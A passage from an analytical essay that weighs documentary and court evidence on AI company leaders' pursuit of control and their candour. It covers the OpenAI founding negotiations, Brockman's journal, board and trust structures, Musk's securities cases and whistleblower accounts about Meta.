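He still made a detailed offer in mid-September. He would appoint four directors, the other three founders would hold three seats, and the board would grow to 12 or perhaps 16 members. On a board of 16 he would have a quarter of the votes, which he called his "min comfort level". If everyone else invited onto the board opposed the four founders, he wrote, "we should probably lose."

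Musk testified that his majority would have shrunk as OpenAI took on more shareholders, and he compared it with his stake in Tesla, which had fallen to about 15%. *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* (Ortutay, 2026) reports OpenAI's answer that nothing guaranteed this. The email partly supports both positions. Musk did plan for a larger board, but each new director would have needed the approval of all but one of the existing directors, so any two of his four appointees could have rejected every candidate, as could the other founders.

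The Tesla comparison also gives Musk's case little support. His share of Tesla shrank, but in early 2024 he wrote that he was uncomfortable making the company a leader in AI without about 25% of the votes, and that he would otherwise prefer to build products elsewhere. *Elon Musk's Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX After Its Public* (2026) quotes him as writing that this share was enough "to be influential, but not so much that I can't be overturned".

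Altman has testified that Musk first proposed taking 90% of the equity and that his later proposals "always" gave him a majority, according to Hairsine. Bloomberg reported that Altman also said Musk claimed to want control only in the early days but would not sign a contract saying so. If Altman is right, this refusal is more revealing than the size of the stake, because Musk had little to lose by signing if he really expected to give up control. But Altman was a defendant when he testified, and he was recalling events from nine years earlier.

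### The "AGI dictatorship" email

On 20 September, Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts" on behalf of himself and Brockman. It criticises all four founders, though people usually quote it against Musk.

Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he didn't want this, but the negotiation had shown them that control was extremely important to him. For example, he insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, though he also told them he hated the job. They worried that he would keep his power "despite current intent to the contrary", and thought it "a bad idea to create a structure where you could become a dictator".

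They told Altman that they could not fully trust his judgement because "we don't understand your cost function", meaning that they didn't know what he was trying to achieve. He wanted to be chief executive too, and they said his stated reasons kept changing. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and "How does it connect to your political goals?" But they also praised him for counterbalancing Musk and for holding firm on long-term control when they had not.

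The emails mention Demis Hassabis only as someone to fear. Other OpenAI founders wrote that they shared Musk's concern that Hassabis could create an AGI dictatorship, but they gave no example of anything he had done. In 2016 Musk had written that DeepMind had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy", also without quoting anyone there. These emails are good evidence that OpenAI's founders feared Hassabis but almost no evidence about Hassabis himself, because all of the writers were his competitors.

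In an email, Sutskever and Brockman admitted that the prospect of financial returns had led them to avoid the question of control. Musk replied nine minutes later that the email was "the final straw". He said he would stop funding OpenAI until the two firmly committed to stay, and ended the discussions. Altman wrote that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

Musk has since said that the others had gone back on their agreement, which he found "somewhat disingenuous". He thought they really wanted a for-profit company in which they owned as much as possible, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026).

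### Brockman's private notes

Brockman's journal partly supports that suspicion. In September 2017 he wrote that this was "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He also wrote that accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both "our ability to choose" and "the economics". Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers quoted the notes in her January 2026 order sending the case to trial, according to Fortune (2026).

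In the same month, Brockman and Sutskever emailed Musk to say how much they wanted to work with him and that they were "happy to give up on the equity". Brockman may have changed his mind between the journal entry and the email. If he hadn't, the email was warmer than he felt, which is a reason to trust a document more when its author had nobody to persuade.

Brockman testified that he had been trying to work out whether he would be satisfied with his work life, according to *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman*. His OpenAI stake is now worth almost $30 billion. OpenAI acknowledged that Brockman's journal is real, but Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI cofounder's notes seemingly point to plan with Altman to oust Musk* pointed out that the company's rebuttal of Musk's filing did not address the passage about a billion dollars. Wanting to be rich is common among startup founders, and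 the entry doesn't show that Brockman cared only about money.

The November entries bear more directly on honesty. Musk was asking Brockman and Sutskever to commit to the nonprofit. Brockman wrote that he didn't want to say they were committed, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A "b-corp" here means a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.) He also wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out", and that if they went ahead without Musk, "his story will correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end".

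Musk's lawyers presented these lines as evidence of concealment. OpenAI replied that Brockman was explaining to himself why he should not make a promise he might break, and that he and Sutskever never accepted Musk's terms. In the next lines, which the filing left out, Brockman drafts a more guarded answer about having concerns and wanting to see how fundraising went, which favours OpenAI's reading. But Fortune reported that he wrote the entry after a meeting in which he and Altman assured Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. If they gave that assurance without reservations, Brockman was at least withholding his doubts. A recording of the meeting or Musk's own notes would help show whether they did. The jury never reached the question of concealment.

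The journal also records Altman's position in early November. He wanted Musk to stay involved and hoped to avoid a "war", but if Brockman and Sutskever were going to be unhappy with the nonprofit, "let's figure out the b-corp". Seven weeks earlier he had told Musk he was enthusiastic about the nonprofit. This could be an early case of Altman telling different people different things, as colleagues later alleged, or he may have changed his mind. If the later allegations are used to interpret the journal entry, the entry can't also serve as separate evidence for them.

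### Tesla and the question of succession

After the negotiations failed, Musk began to argue that OpenAI should join Tesla, where he was chief executive. On 31 January 2018 he wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Andrej Karpathy, whom Musk had recruited from OpenAI to Tesla, suggested the same day that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow". Musk forwarded the suggestion to Brockman and Sutskever, saying that Karpathy was "exactly right" and that Tesla was the only path that could even hope to compete with Google.

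The merger would have given Musk much of the control he had failed to get in September. It would also have given OpenAI the money it needed, which was far more than donors were giving. Musk seems to have believed his forecast. He left the board in February, and in December he put OpenAI's chance of staying relevant without dramatic change at "0%. Not 1%." When OpenAI announced its for-profit arm in 2019, he asked the company to state explicitly that he had no financial interest in it. If he had mainly wanted money, he would probably have taken the shares that OpenAI says it repeatedly offered him.

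Altman's best-known story about the negotiations has less support. He testified that his co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control when he died, and that Musk said "something like" he hadn't thought about it much, but "maybe I should pass it to my children". Altman called the moment "hair-raising". OpenAI had mentioned the remark in its January post, but quoted no note of it from 2017. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* omitted the "maybe", summarising Altman as saying that Musk wanted control to pass to his children.

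If Altman's memory is accurate, Musk's answer to the question about death suggests that he was asking for control of a technology he considered extremely dangerous without having thought about who would hold it after him. But the answer was improvised, so it is poor evidence of a plan. According to OpenAI, Musk also said he wanted so much because he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars and had suffered in the past from not having control.

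### Anthropic and DeepMind

No lawsuit has produced a comparable set of documents from Dario Amodei or Hassabis, so there is less evidence about them. That difference is weak evidence of how much power either man wanted.

According to deposition extracts that thezvi quoted, Sutskever's 2023 memo about Altman mentioned that Amodei, while still at OpenAI, had wanted to run all of its research and have Brockman fired. That would be an ordinary corporate bid for control. But Sutskever was unsure of the details, so the claim is weak without a message from Amodei himself.

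Amodei had a much bigger opportunity in November 2023, just after OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman. Reuters reported at the time, citing people briefed on the matter, that the board had approached Amodei about replacing Altman and possibly merging OpenAI with Anthropic, and that he had declined both. Sutskever later testified that he did not know whether Helen Toner had contacted Anthropic or the other way round. He recalled that he opposed a proposal for Anthropic to take over OpenAI's leadership, and said the other directors were more favourable to it. Toner has called his account untrue.

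Who made the first call matters for judging Amodei. If the board did, he turned down control of his largest competitor. If Anthropic did, its leaders tried to take over a rival during a crisis, although the talks ended within days. The first message or a phone log would show who called first, but neither is public.

Hassabis and his co-founders sold DeepMind to Google in 2014 and then spent years seeking more independence from Google. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had sought a legal structure like a nonprofit's, arguing that no single company should control such powerful AI. Google refused, and the talks ended that spring.

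This was an attempt to weaken an overseer, so it counts as control-seeking. Whether it would have made Hassabis more powerful depends on who would have sat on the new board and whether they could have dismissed him, which a draft charter would show. Without one, the episode is consistent with Hassabis wanting outside supervision and also with him wanting less supervision from his employer.

### The powers they hold now

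Musk is the hardest of the five to remove. He kept more than 82% of the votes in SpaceX, which owns xAI, after its share offering, according to the June prospectus cited in JBizNews' *Going Public, Staying in Command* (2026). Only holders of the Class B shares can remove him as chief executive, chairman or director, and he controls those shares (Fortune, 2026). SpaceX's charter also lets him run competing businesses, according to Fortune's *SpaceX finally files IPO prospectus* (2026).

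Mark Zuckerberg's position at Meta is similar. *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a shareholder proposal on the website of the investor network PRI, said he held 61% of the votes and about 13% of the stock. Meta's *Schedule 14C* reported that a group of Chan Zuckerberg holding companies alone held about 56% of the votes in October 2026. Meta's shareholders rejected a slate of outside investors' proposals at the 2026 annual meeting, according to Barchart's *Meta Platforms investors reject proposals as Zuckerberg bets big on AI* (2026), but Zuckerberg could have defeated the proposals alone. The shareholder proposal criticized Meta for not publishing results for each class of shares, which would show how other shareholders voted.

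Altman has no such block of votes. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation controls the for-profit company and can appoint and remove its directors, who can dismiss him. But when OpenAI adopted this structure in October 2025, the two boards had nearly the same members, including Altman, so the foundation is a weaker second check on him than the formal structure suggests. In 2023 OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss him but could not make the dismissal last.

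Anthropic created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no shares in the company and can elect a majority of its directors. Those directors could dismiss Amodei. As Anthropic described the arrangement in 2023, a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, so the trust's check on him depends partly on who owns the shares.

Hassabis has the least formal power. Alphabet's management can replace him. Nolan reported that he has been Google DeepMind's chairman since August 2026, while Koray Kavukcuoglu runs its daily operations. However, Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have control over Alphabet itself because they together hold a majority of its votes.

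### From wanting control to misusing it

Ruth might ask for a majority of the votes in the bakery company because she fears her partners will sell it to a careless chain, or because she wants to stop anyone from asking about the oven. She would probably give the first reason either way.

The AI founders have all given a version of that reason. In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that if someone was going to build AI anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Musk wrote in 2016 that no one company or person should control it. Sutskever and Brockman said they resisted Musk to prevent a dictatorship, and DeepMind's founders wanted independence so that Google would not have sole control. Amodei has argued that safety-minded developers should be at the frontier because others will be there anyway. Many of these men probably meant it, but someone who wanted power for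 its own sake could say the same thing, so the explanation is weak evidence of their motives. Wanting control is also weak evidence, since founders of ordinary companies want it too.

Whether a leader accepts limits that bind him is more informative. Anthropic's trust is such a limit, though an imperfect one. Altman's record is mixed. He testified that AGI should not be under one person's control, "no matter how good their intents are", according to Ortutay and O'Brien. But in June 2015 he had proposed that five people, including himself and Musk, decide how to use the technology "for the good of the world" whenever that wasn't obvious. The other four could have outvoted him, but people outside the group would have had no vote.

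Musk does worst on this test. He wrote in 2024 that others should be able to overturn him at Tesla, but nobody has that power at SpaceX. In February 2025 a consortium led by xAI formally offered to take over OpenAI, and Musk said he wanted to return it to open, safety-focused work. Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chairman, testified that a purchase of the nonprofit by for-profit investors seemed to contradict the spirit of Musk's lawsuit. In Musk's favour, he disclosed his voting power to SpaceX's investors, who still bought the shares.

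None of this shows that Musk wants control for a bad purpose, and Sutskever and Brockman did not claim that he did. They argued in 2017 that a person's present intentions are a poor safeguard, because he may want something else once he has power. The same argument applies equally to the control Zuckerberg's shares give him, and it would have applied to Altman if he had received the terms Musk asked for.

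## Court and regulatory findings on Elon Musk's statements

SpaceX's public shareholders can't outvote Musk, but they can sue him if he misleads them. Investors and the SEC have sued him several times over what he said, or failed to say, about Tesla and Twitter. As a result, judges and juries have decided whether some of his statements were true, which no court has done for the accusations against Altman.

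### What a settlement, a ruling, a verdict and an appeal decide

An executive sued by a regulator over a public statement may settle because she lied or because a trial would cost more than the settlement. Defendants who settle with the SEC usually do so "without admitting or denying" its allegations, so a settlement alone does not establish that the executive lied.

If Ruth's shareholders sue as well, a judge can rule before the trial that her announcement was false, provided the evidence is so one-sided that no reasonable jury could disagree. The jury must accept that ruling and decide the rest of the case. A verdict covers every point the shareholders need to prove, though jurors don't explain their reasons. The trial judge can then overturn the verdict if the evidence could not support it. A judge who lets it stand has found only that a reasonable jury could have reached it.

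An appeals court hears no witnesses and deals mainly with legal questions. Ruth could therefore win an appeal because the trial judge made a legal mistake, even if no one concluded that the oven had passed.

Investors who sue for securities fraud over a false statement have to prove five things:

- The statement was false or misleading.
- It was material, meaning that it would have significantly changed the information available to a reasonable investor.
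- The speaker knew it was false, or was deliberately reckless about whether it was true.
- The investors relied on it. Courts usually presume this for widely traded shares, because the price reflects public statements and investors rely on the price.
- The falsehood caused the investors to lose money.

Investors who prove only four of these lose the case.

### "Funding secured"

On 7 August 2018, Musk tweeted that he was considering taking Tesla private at $420 a share and had "funding secured". He added in another tweet that investor support was confirmed. No buyout followed. In September the SEC charged him with securities fraud, alleging that he had never discussed key terms, including the price, with any potential backer.

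Musk settled within days. He paid a $20 million fine, stepped down as Tesla's chairman and agreed to let the company's lawyers review some of his posts in advance, according to The American Bazaar. In 2022 he said that the funding really was secured and that the SEC had forced him to admit he lied, but the settlement contained no admission.

Tesla investors also sued. Judge Edward Chen ruled in 2022, before the trial, that both statements were false and that Musk had been at least reckless in making them. Musk had talked to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund about a buyout, but the talks were preliminary. The jurors had to accept Chen's ruling, yet in February 2023 they found for Musk after deliberating for about two hours.

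OPB's *Jury finds Elon Musk misled investors during Twitter purchase* (2026) describes the 2023 jury as absolving Musk of wrongdoing, which goes too far because the verdict did not mean his tweets were true. The jurors may have decided that the false details were not material or did not cause the investors' losses.

Musk testified that he believed the Saudi fund was committed and that he could also have sold SpaceX shares to pay for the deal. If that testimony is true, he overstated a prospect he believed in. The case is therefore better evidence that he was reckless with facts than that he lied.

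### The Tesla pay case

Richard Tornetta, a Tesla shareholder, challenged the pay plan, worth up to $55.8 billion, that Tesla's board gave Musk in 2018. Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick of the Delaware Court of Chancery tried the case without a jury, so her January 2024 decision includes detailed reasons, unlike a jury verdict.

McCormick found that Musk controlled Tesla for the purposes of the pay plan, although he owned only about 22% of its shares. She pointed to his dominance as chief executive and his close ties to the directors who were supposed to bargain with him. She also found that the document Tesla sent shareholders before the vote wrongly described key directors as independent and left out important details of how the company arrived at the terms. She concluded that shareholders had therefore approved the plan without the information they needed, and she cancelled it.

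These findings are stronger evidence about Musk's power than about his honesty, because Tesla issued the document and McCormick did not have to decide whether Musk intended to mislead anyone. But Musk knew about his ties to the directors, and shareholders needed to know about them too.

Tesla's shareholders approved the plan again in June 2024, after McCormick had published her findings, which suggests that many would have supported it the first time even with full information. McCormick still refused to restore it. The Delaware Supreme Court restored it in December 2025, holding that cancellation was the wrong remedy because it left Musk unpaid for six years of work. The court awarded Tornetta $1 in nominal damages and did not decide whether McCormick's trial-court findings about Musk's control and the disclosures were correct.

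### The late disclosure of Musk's Twitter stake

The SEC sued Musk again in January 2025, alleging that he was late to report his stake in Twitter before he offered to buy the company. At the time, investors had ten days to disclose that they owned more than 5% of a public company's voting shares. According to the SEC's *Amended Complaint* (2026), the trust that held Musk's shares passed 5% on 14 March 2022, so the report was due on 24 March. He filed it on 4 April, and Twitter's share price rose 27% that day.

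Between the deadline and the filing, the trust bought about 13 million more shares for just over $500 million. At the closing price on 4 April, those shares would have cost roughly $144 million more. That is close to the $150 million the SEC said Musk had saved at the sellers' expense.

A late report breaks this rule whatever the reason, so the SEC did not have to prove that Musk delayed on purpose. It alleged that a broker had repeatedly suggested getting legal advice about disclosure, but that neither Musk nor his wealth manager did so in February or March. They may have been careless, or they may have avoided advice they did not want to hear.

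The form Musk used is more relevant to his honesty than the delay. It was for investors who were not seeking to change or influence control of the company. The SEC alleged that four days before he filed it, he told Twitter's chief executive and board members that he was considering buying the company, and that he accepted a board seat the day before he filed. A day after filing, he switched to the form for investors seeking influence. If the SEC's account of those conversations is correct, the first form gave investors a false picture of his intentions. But the SEC charged Musk only with filing late, and no court ruled on either point.

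In the settlement that ended the case, the trust agreed to pay $1.5 million without admitting or denying the allegations, and the SEC agreed to drop its claim against Musk personally, according to the SEC's *Elon Musk and Elon Musk Revocable Trust Dated July 22, 2003* (2026). The payment is about 1% of the alleged saving. Musk's lawyer said the SEC had asked in December 2024 for more than $200 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Agrees to Pay $1.5 Million Over SEC Twitter Stake Case* (2026).

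Judge Sparkle Sooknanan approved the settlement in July 2026 despite what she called "significant misgivings". The SEC acknowledged that it had never settled such a case with only a trust, and Musk was the trust's sole trustee and beneficiary. Gerut (2026), in *Elon Musk’s judge has ‘significant misgivings’ about $1.5 million Twitter settlement*, noted that Musk had given millions to President Trump's election campaign and worked in his administration. Sooknanan wrote that voters would have to judge whether the government had done enough, because a court can reject a settlement only on narrow grounds.

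The SEC defended the penalty as a record for this kind of violation and cited the risk and cost of continuing the case, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Defends Settlement With Musk After Judge Cites ‘Red Flags’*. Political favour or ordinary caution could explain the low figure, so it is weak evidence of whether the allegations were true.

### Pampena v. Musk

Musk agreed in April 2022 to buy Twitter for $54.20 a share, or about $44 billion, and waived his right to examine its business first. Tesla's share price then fell, so he would have to sell more of his Tesla shares to pay for the deal. In July he tried to end the agreement, and Twitter sued to enforce it. He completed the purchase at the original price in October.

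Investors who had sold Twitter shares or options between 13 May and 4 October brought a class action against Musk. They made four claims at a trial in San Francisco in March 2026. Judge Charles Breyer reviewed the verdict in July.

| Claim | Jury's decision, 20 March | Breyer's ruling, 6 July |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May tweet: the deal was "temporarily on hold" pending details about fake accounts | Musk liable | Upheld |
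| 16 May remark on a podcast: "probably 20 percent" of users were fake | Musk not liable | No change |
| 17 May tweet: the deal "cannot move forward" until Twitter proved its figure for fake accounts | Musk liable | Liability removed |
| A scheme lasting months to push down the share price | Musk not liable | No change |

Musk tweeted on 13 May that the deal was on hold, but he had not told his team to stop work. One of his bankers at Morgan Stanley testified, "We were never directed to put the deal on hold," and Twitter's finance chief said that it was not on hold, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Post-Trial Motions* (2026).

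Musk said he meant that there would be a slight delay and that he would not complete the purchase until he had the information. His lawyers at Quinn Emanuel pointed out in *Defendant's Motion for Judgment as a Matter of Law* (2026) that Brian Belgrave, who represented the investors, took the tweet to mean that the deal was "in jeopardy". It was in jeopardy, because Musk tried to end it two months later. Poritz and Feeley reported in *Musk misled Twitter investors before 2022 buyout, jury says* (2026) that Musk testified, "At no point did I say the deal was canceled." "On hold" could mean a slight delay, but investors would more naturally conclude that something had stopped.

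Breyer also concluded that a jury could find that Musk's stated reason for the delay, fake accounts, was a pretext for escaping or renegotiating the deal. Twitter estimated that fewer than 5% of its daily users were fake, but Musk testified that he had believed before signing the agreement that spam was "running rampant." He also knew that Twitter's figure included the many users who read without posting, while his own impression came from the accounts he could see. Musk had told his biographer that he expected to pay a much lower price, perhaps half.

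The verdict does not establish that Musk lied, because jurors could instead find him liable for deliberate recklessness, and Breyer acknowledged that they might have done so. But the tweet was about Musk's own deal, and he knew what instructions he had given. If he wasn't lying, he was probably using "on hold" very loosely.

The jury rejected the scheme claim, in which the investors' lawyers argued that Musk had spent months deliberately driving down the price. That limits what the verdict shows about his character. The jurors also treated the podcast remark as an opinion, according to OPB. Their decisions are more consistent with a buyer who regretted a deal and posted misleading statements about it than with a long campaign of deception.

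Breyer removed liability for the 17 May tweet because the investors had not proved that it cost them money, but he did not rule that the tweet was true. The investors' only expert on losses, David Tabak, testified that the tweet had kept the share price down but then said he was not offering a formal opinion on that point.

The evidence that the 13 May tweet caused losses was much stronger. Twitter's shares fell 18% over two trading days, according to Claims Journal's *Elon Musk’s Bid to Set Aside Twitter Fraud Verdict Rejected* (2026). They rose more than 20% on 4 October, when Musk said he would complete the purchase. Musk called no expert to dispute Tabak's calculations.

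The jurors set damages of roughly $3 to $8 a share, depending on the day of the sale, but did not set a total. One of the investors' lawyers estimated that Musk might owe $2.6 billion plus interest, while OPB reported $2.1 billion. The final figure will depend on how many investors make valid claims.

### Musk's objections and his appeal

Musk's lawyers argued that the jurors were biased. Breyer agreed that more people in the jury pool disliked Musk than liked him. The lawyers also took it as mockery that the jurors had written one of the daily damages figures, $4.20, in blue ink and the others in black. The number 420 is slang for cannabis, and Musk often jokes about it.

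Breyer answered that the jurors had used blue ink elsewhere on the form, deliberated for more than three days and caught a typing error in their instructions. They had also rejected two of the four claims, which hostile jurors would have had little reason to do. He found that one of the investors' lawyers had improperly urged the jury to send a message, but considered the remark too brief to justify a new trial.

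Breyer himself seems to have agreed with the jury. At a hearing in June, he said it was "readily apparent" that Musk was liable for two false statements, according to Law360's *Musk Fights Uphill To Toss Fraud Verdict Of Twitter Buyout*. But he later removed liability for one of the statements.

Musk set out his appeal to the Ninth Circuit on 23 November. According to *Elon Musk asks US appeals court to throw out Twitter fraud verdict* (2026), he argued that nothing linked the fall in Twitter's share price to anything materially false in the 13 May tweet, and that Breyer should not have allowed a class action because many investors probably did not rely on the tweet. He could win on either argument without showing that the deal was on hold. The jury's finding stands for now, but it is not final.

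### Why Musk's record contains more findings

Courts rule only on statements that someone can sue over. Even if Altman lied to Mira Murati about a safety review, neither she nor any investor would have had much of a case, because she lost no money and no investor traded on what he said. OpenAI has no publicly traded shares, and Anthropic had none until November 2026. Hassabis works for Alphabet, where other executives do most of the talking to investors. The shortage of court findings about Altman, Amodei and Hassabis is therefore very weak evidence that they are more honest than Musk.

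Musk, by contrast, has led a listed company since 2010 and often posts about business without legal review. When one of his posts moves a share price, thousands of investors may lose money, and the possible damages give lawyers a strong incentive to sue.

Zuckerberg is a better comparison because he has led a listed company since 2012. Facebook paid the SEC $100 million in 2019 to settle charges that it had misled investors about the misuse of users' data. In July 2025, Zuckerberg and other current and former directors settled a shareholder lawsuit about privacy on the second day of the trial. Neither settlement produced a finding about his honesty. He may make fewer false statements than Musk, or his announcements may be better vetted and he may be more willing to settle.

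The number of findings about Musk partly reflects his willingness to go to trial instead of settling. Investors have filed more than 7,000 securities class actions since 1995, and fewer than 30 have gone to trial, according to The D&O Diary (2026). Musk was a defendant in two of those trials, although he settled both of his cases with the SEC.

These explanations don't account for everything. In 2018 and 2022, Musk tweeted something false about the status of a takeover, and investors reacted. A judge examined the first episode, and a different judge and jury examined the second, using different evidence. This is some reason to think Musk is unusually careless with the truth when he addresses markets. But both episodes involved his own posts about takeovers, so they are much weaker evidence of how he would report to directors or safety regulators.

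A fairer comparison would check the factual claims each leader made to investors over the same period and count the errors that favoured the speaker. This would be easier now that Amodei has public shareholders, who could sue him over a misleading statement as Twitter's investors sued Musk.

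## Whistleblower accounts of Meta's leadership

Mark Zuckerberg settled the investor cases against him, so most of the evidence about his conduct comes from inside Meta. Since 2021, several current and former employees have taken internal research, emails and complaints to regulators and Congress. State attorneys general have obtained many more documents through lawsuits over harm to young users.

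Whistleblowers have access through their jobs to information that outsiders can't see. They copy documents or write down what they remember, and take this to a body that can investigate, such as the SEC or a congressional committee. The company often responds that the whistleblower misunderstood the documents or left with a grudge. Complaints about unsafe products often go to the SEC because it can punish a company for misleading investors about them, although it doesn't regulate the products.

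Most of Meta's whistleblowers worked well below Zuckerberg, so they are better witnesses to what the company knew than to what he knew. A document they leak can show that the company received a warning without showing that he read it.

### Frances Haugen

Haugen was a product manager on the Facebook team that dealt with election misinformation. Before she left in 2021, she copied tens of thousands of pages from the company's internal network. She gave them to the SEC, Congress and the Wall Street Journal, and testified before a Senate subcommittee on 5 October 2021.

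The best-known page was a 2019 slide about Instagram that read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues. It also said that for every problem in the research except body image, 11 of the 12, more of the girls who struggled with the problem said Instagram helped than said it made things worse. This reply fairly corrects some of the headlines, but it doesn't refute the finding about body image.

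Haugen did not attend Zuckerberg's meetings. Her main point about him was that his voting control left nobody able to hold him to account, which is not evidence of a particular decision. One of her documents does describe a decision. In 2020, staff proposed changing how Facebook ranked posts because the existing formula rewarded angry and false ones. According to the Journal, an employee wrote after a meeting with Zuckerberg that Zuckerberg would not apply the change widely if it materially reduced the interactions the formula was meant to increase. The note was written at the time and shows what he prioritized, but the choice was not dishonest.

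His public statements raise more doubt about his candour. In March 2021 he told a House hearing that the research he had seen suggested that using social apps to connect with people could have mental health benefits. The Journal reported that a 2020 presentation to him cited the Instagram research. If he took in that part of the presentation, his answer was true but misleading, because members of Congress were asking about harm to children and he gave them only the favourable findings. He may not have noticed the citation, though, so notes of what he said in response to the presentation would be better evidence.

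Zuckerberg wrote that it was "just not true" that the company put profit ahead of safety, and asked why a company that wanted to ignore research would pay for so much of it. The question is a good one, but a company can pay for research and still reject the remedies its researchers propose. The SEC appears never to have brought a case based on Haugen's complaints. States investigated Meta, and dozens sued it in 2023.

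### Arturo Béjar

Béjar ran a Facebook engineering group responsible for user safety until 2015 and returned in 2019 as a consultant on Instagram. He had better access than Haugen because he knew Zuckerberg and could write to him directly. On the day Haugen testified, he emailed Zuckerberg, his deputy Sheryl Sandberg, the Instagram head Adam Mosseri and another executive. He described a survey in which about one in eight users under 16 reported unwanted sexual advances on Instagram in the previous week.

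In November 2023 Béjar told a Senate subcommittee that Sandberg and Mosseri had responded but Zuckerberg never had. Meta answered that such surveys measure users' perceptions rather than the amount of content that breaks its rules. It also said it had built new safety features in response to the surveys.

The email is strong evidence that Béjar sent Zuckerberg the figures on a known date. Zuckerberg may have missed the message or left it to Mosseri, so the email is weak evidence of what he decided. His emails to Mosseri from that week could show which happened.

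A lawsuit that Massachusetts filed in 2023 offers a clearer example of a decision by Zuckerberg than the whistleblower accounts do. According to the complaint, Meta's staff wanted to ban camera filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and outside experts had warned about the effects on girls. Zuckerberg rejected the ban in 2020, writing that there was clear demand for the filters and that he had seen no data showing harm. An executive replied that she respected his decision but thought it was wrong given the risks. Zuckerberg knew of the objection, made the choice himself and gave his reasons to the people who disagreed, so the episode is stronger evidence of a lack of caution than of a lack of candour.

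### Sarah Wynn-Williams and China

Wynn-Williams was a director of global public policy at Facebook until the company dismissed her in 2017. She filed a complaint with the SEC, and in March 2025 she published the memoir *Careless People*. She testified to a Senate subcommittee the following month, after an arbitrator had barred her from promoting the book. She said Facebook had developed censorship tools in the hope of entering China, briefed Chinese officials on its technology, including AI, and misled Congress about these efforts.

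She described Zuckerberg as personally committed to entering China. Meta does not dispute that he was interested, but said that he had been open about this at the time, that it had dropped the plans by 2019 and that it does not operate its services there. It called her testimony "divorced from reality" and said it had dismissed her for poor performance and toxic behaviour.

The most useful charge to check concerns written answers Zuckerberg gave senators in 2018. He said that because China had blocked Facebook, the company could not know exactly how the government would apply its content laws there. If Facebook had spent years discussing those laws with officials and designing tools to comply with them, the answer left out what the senators most needed to know, even if the word "exactly" kept it literally true. Wynn-Williams saw the planning first-hand, but she left the company before the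 answers were drafted. Drafts with comments from Zuckerberg or his lawyers could show whether anyone deliberately omitted the planning. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on her claims.

### WhatsApp security and virtual reality

Attaullah Baig, a former head of security at WhatsApp, sued Meta in September 2025. He alleged that about 1,500 engineers could reach sensitive user data without adequate controls, that the company did too little about account hacking, and that managers retaliated when he complained. He said he had written directly to Zuckerberg, alleging among other things that security reports had been falsified. Meta said it had fired him for poor performance and that he was distorting its work. It also said the federal agency that reviews retaliation complaints had dismissed his. That decision concerned how Meta treated Baig and does not settle whether WhatsApp was secure.

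Since 2020 a Federal Trade Commission order has required Zuckerberg to certify personally, every quarter, that Meta's privacy programme meets the order's terms. If he read Baig's letters, believed them and signed anyway, he made a false statement to a regulator. If he asked his security staff and they told him Baig was mistaken, he may have signed in good faith. Baig's letters alone don't show which happened.

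The day after Baig sued, former Meta researchers Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage told a Senate subcommittee that the company had suppressed research on children in virtual reality. Sattizahn said that during an interview in Germany, a teenager told the team that adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother. According to Sattizahn, a manager ordered the team to delete the recording and notes. Other employees gave Congress documents in which company lawyers advised researchers on how to handle sensitive topics. Meta said the claims combined a few examples into a false narrative, and that it had approved nearly 180 studies in this area since 2022, including some on youth safety.

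The number of studies doesn't refute the charge, because a company can approve many studies and still delete an awkward result. But the researchers' public evidence was about lawyers and managers, and included no instruction from Zuckerberg. As chief executive, he is responsible for the company's research rules, but that doesn't mean he knew about the interview in Germany.

### What the 2026 trials decided

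The lawsuits over young users and a separate privacy case reached juries in 2026. The table gives the main results, from three 2026 ABC News articles: *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court*, *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* and *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*.

| Case | Result | Status when last reported |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles: a young woman's suit against Meta and YouTube | March: jury found both companies negligent and awarded $6 million | Meta appealed in July |
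| New Mexico: child safety | March: jury set a $375 million penalty. August: judge found a public nuisance and ordered $567 million for treatment and prevention | Meta said it would appeal the August ruling |
| Oakland: the states' joint case | August: Meta settled for up to $18 billion over ten years without admitting wrongdoing | The settlement needed court approval |
| New Mexico: privacy | September: jury found 43.9 million violations. October: judge set a $25 billion penalty | Meta was expected to appeal |

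These decisions all concern companies. In 2024 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed claims that Zuckerberg was personally liable for concealing harm to young users. She held that controlling Meta did not make him liable without specific allegations that he had taken part in the concealment. She ruled before any trial and did not decide whether he had in fact taken part.

Zuckerberg testified in Los Angeles on 18 February, according to KLCC's *Meta knowingly misled children and teens about safety, NM jury finds* (2026). The plaintiff's lawyer showed him old emails in which he had set goals for increasing the time people spent on the company's apps, and contrasted them with his 2024 testimony to Congress that Meta did not set its teams such goals. Zuckerberg said the company used to have such goals but had since changed its approach, and he denied that his testimony to Congress was inaccurate.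 What he told Congress and what he said in court can both be true if Congress was asking about the present. The jury found Meta negligent in its design and warnings, which did not require deciding whether he had misled Congress. Jamaica Gleaner's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reported Meta's notice of appeal. 채 (2026), in *메타(페북·인스타 운영사), SNS에 중독된 10대들에게 거액 주고*, reported that Meta settled with two more teenage plaintiffs in October, just before their trial.

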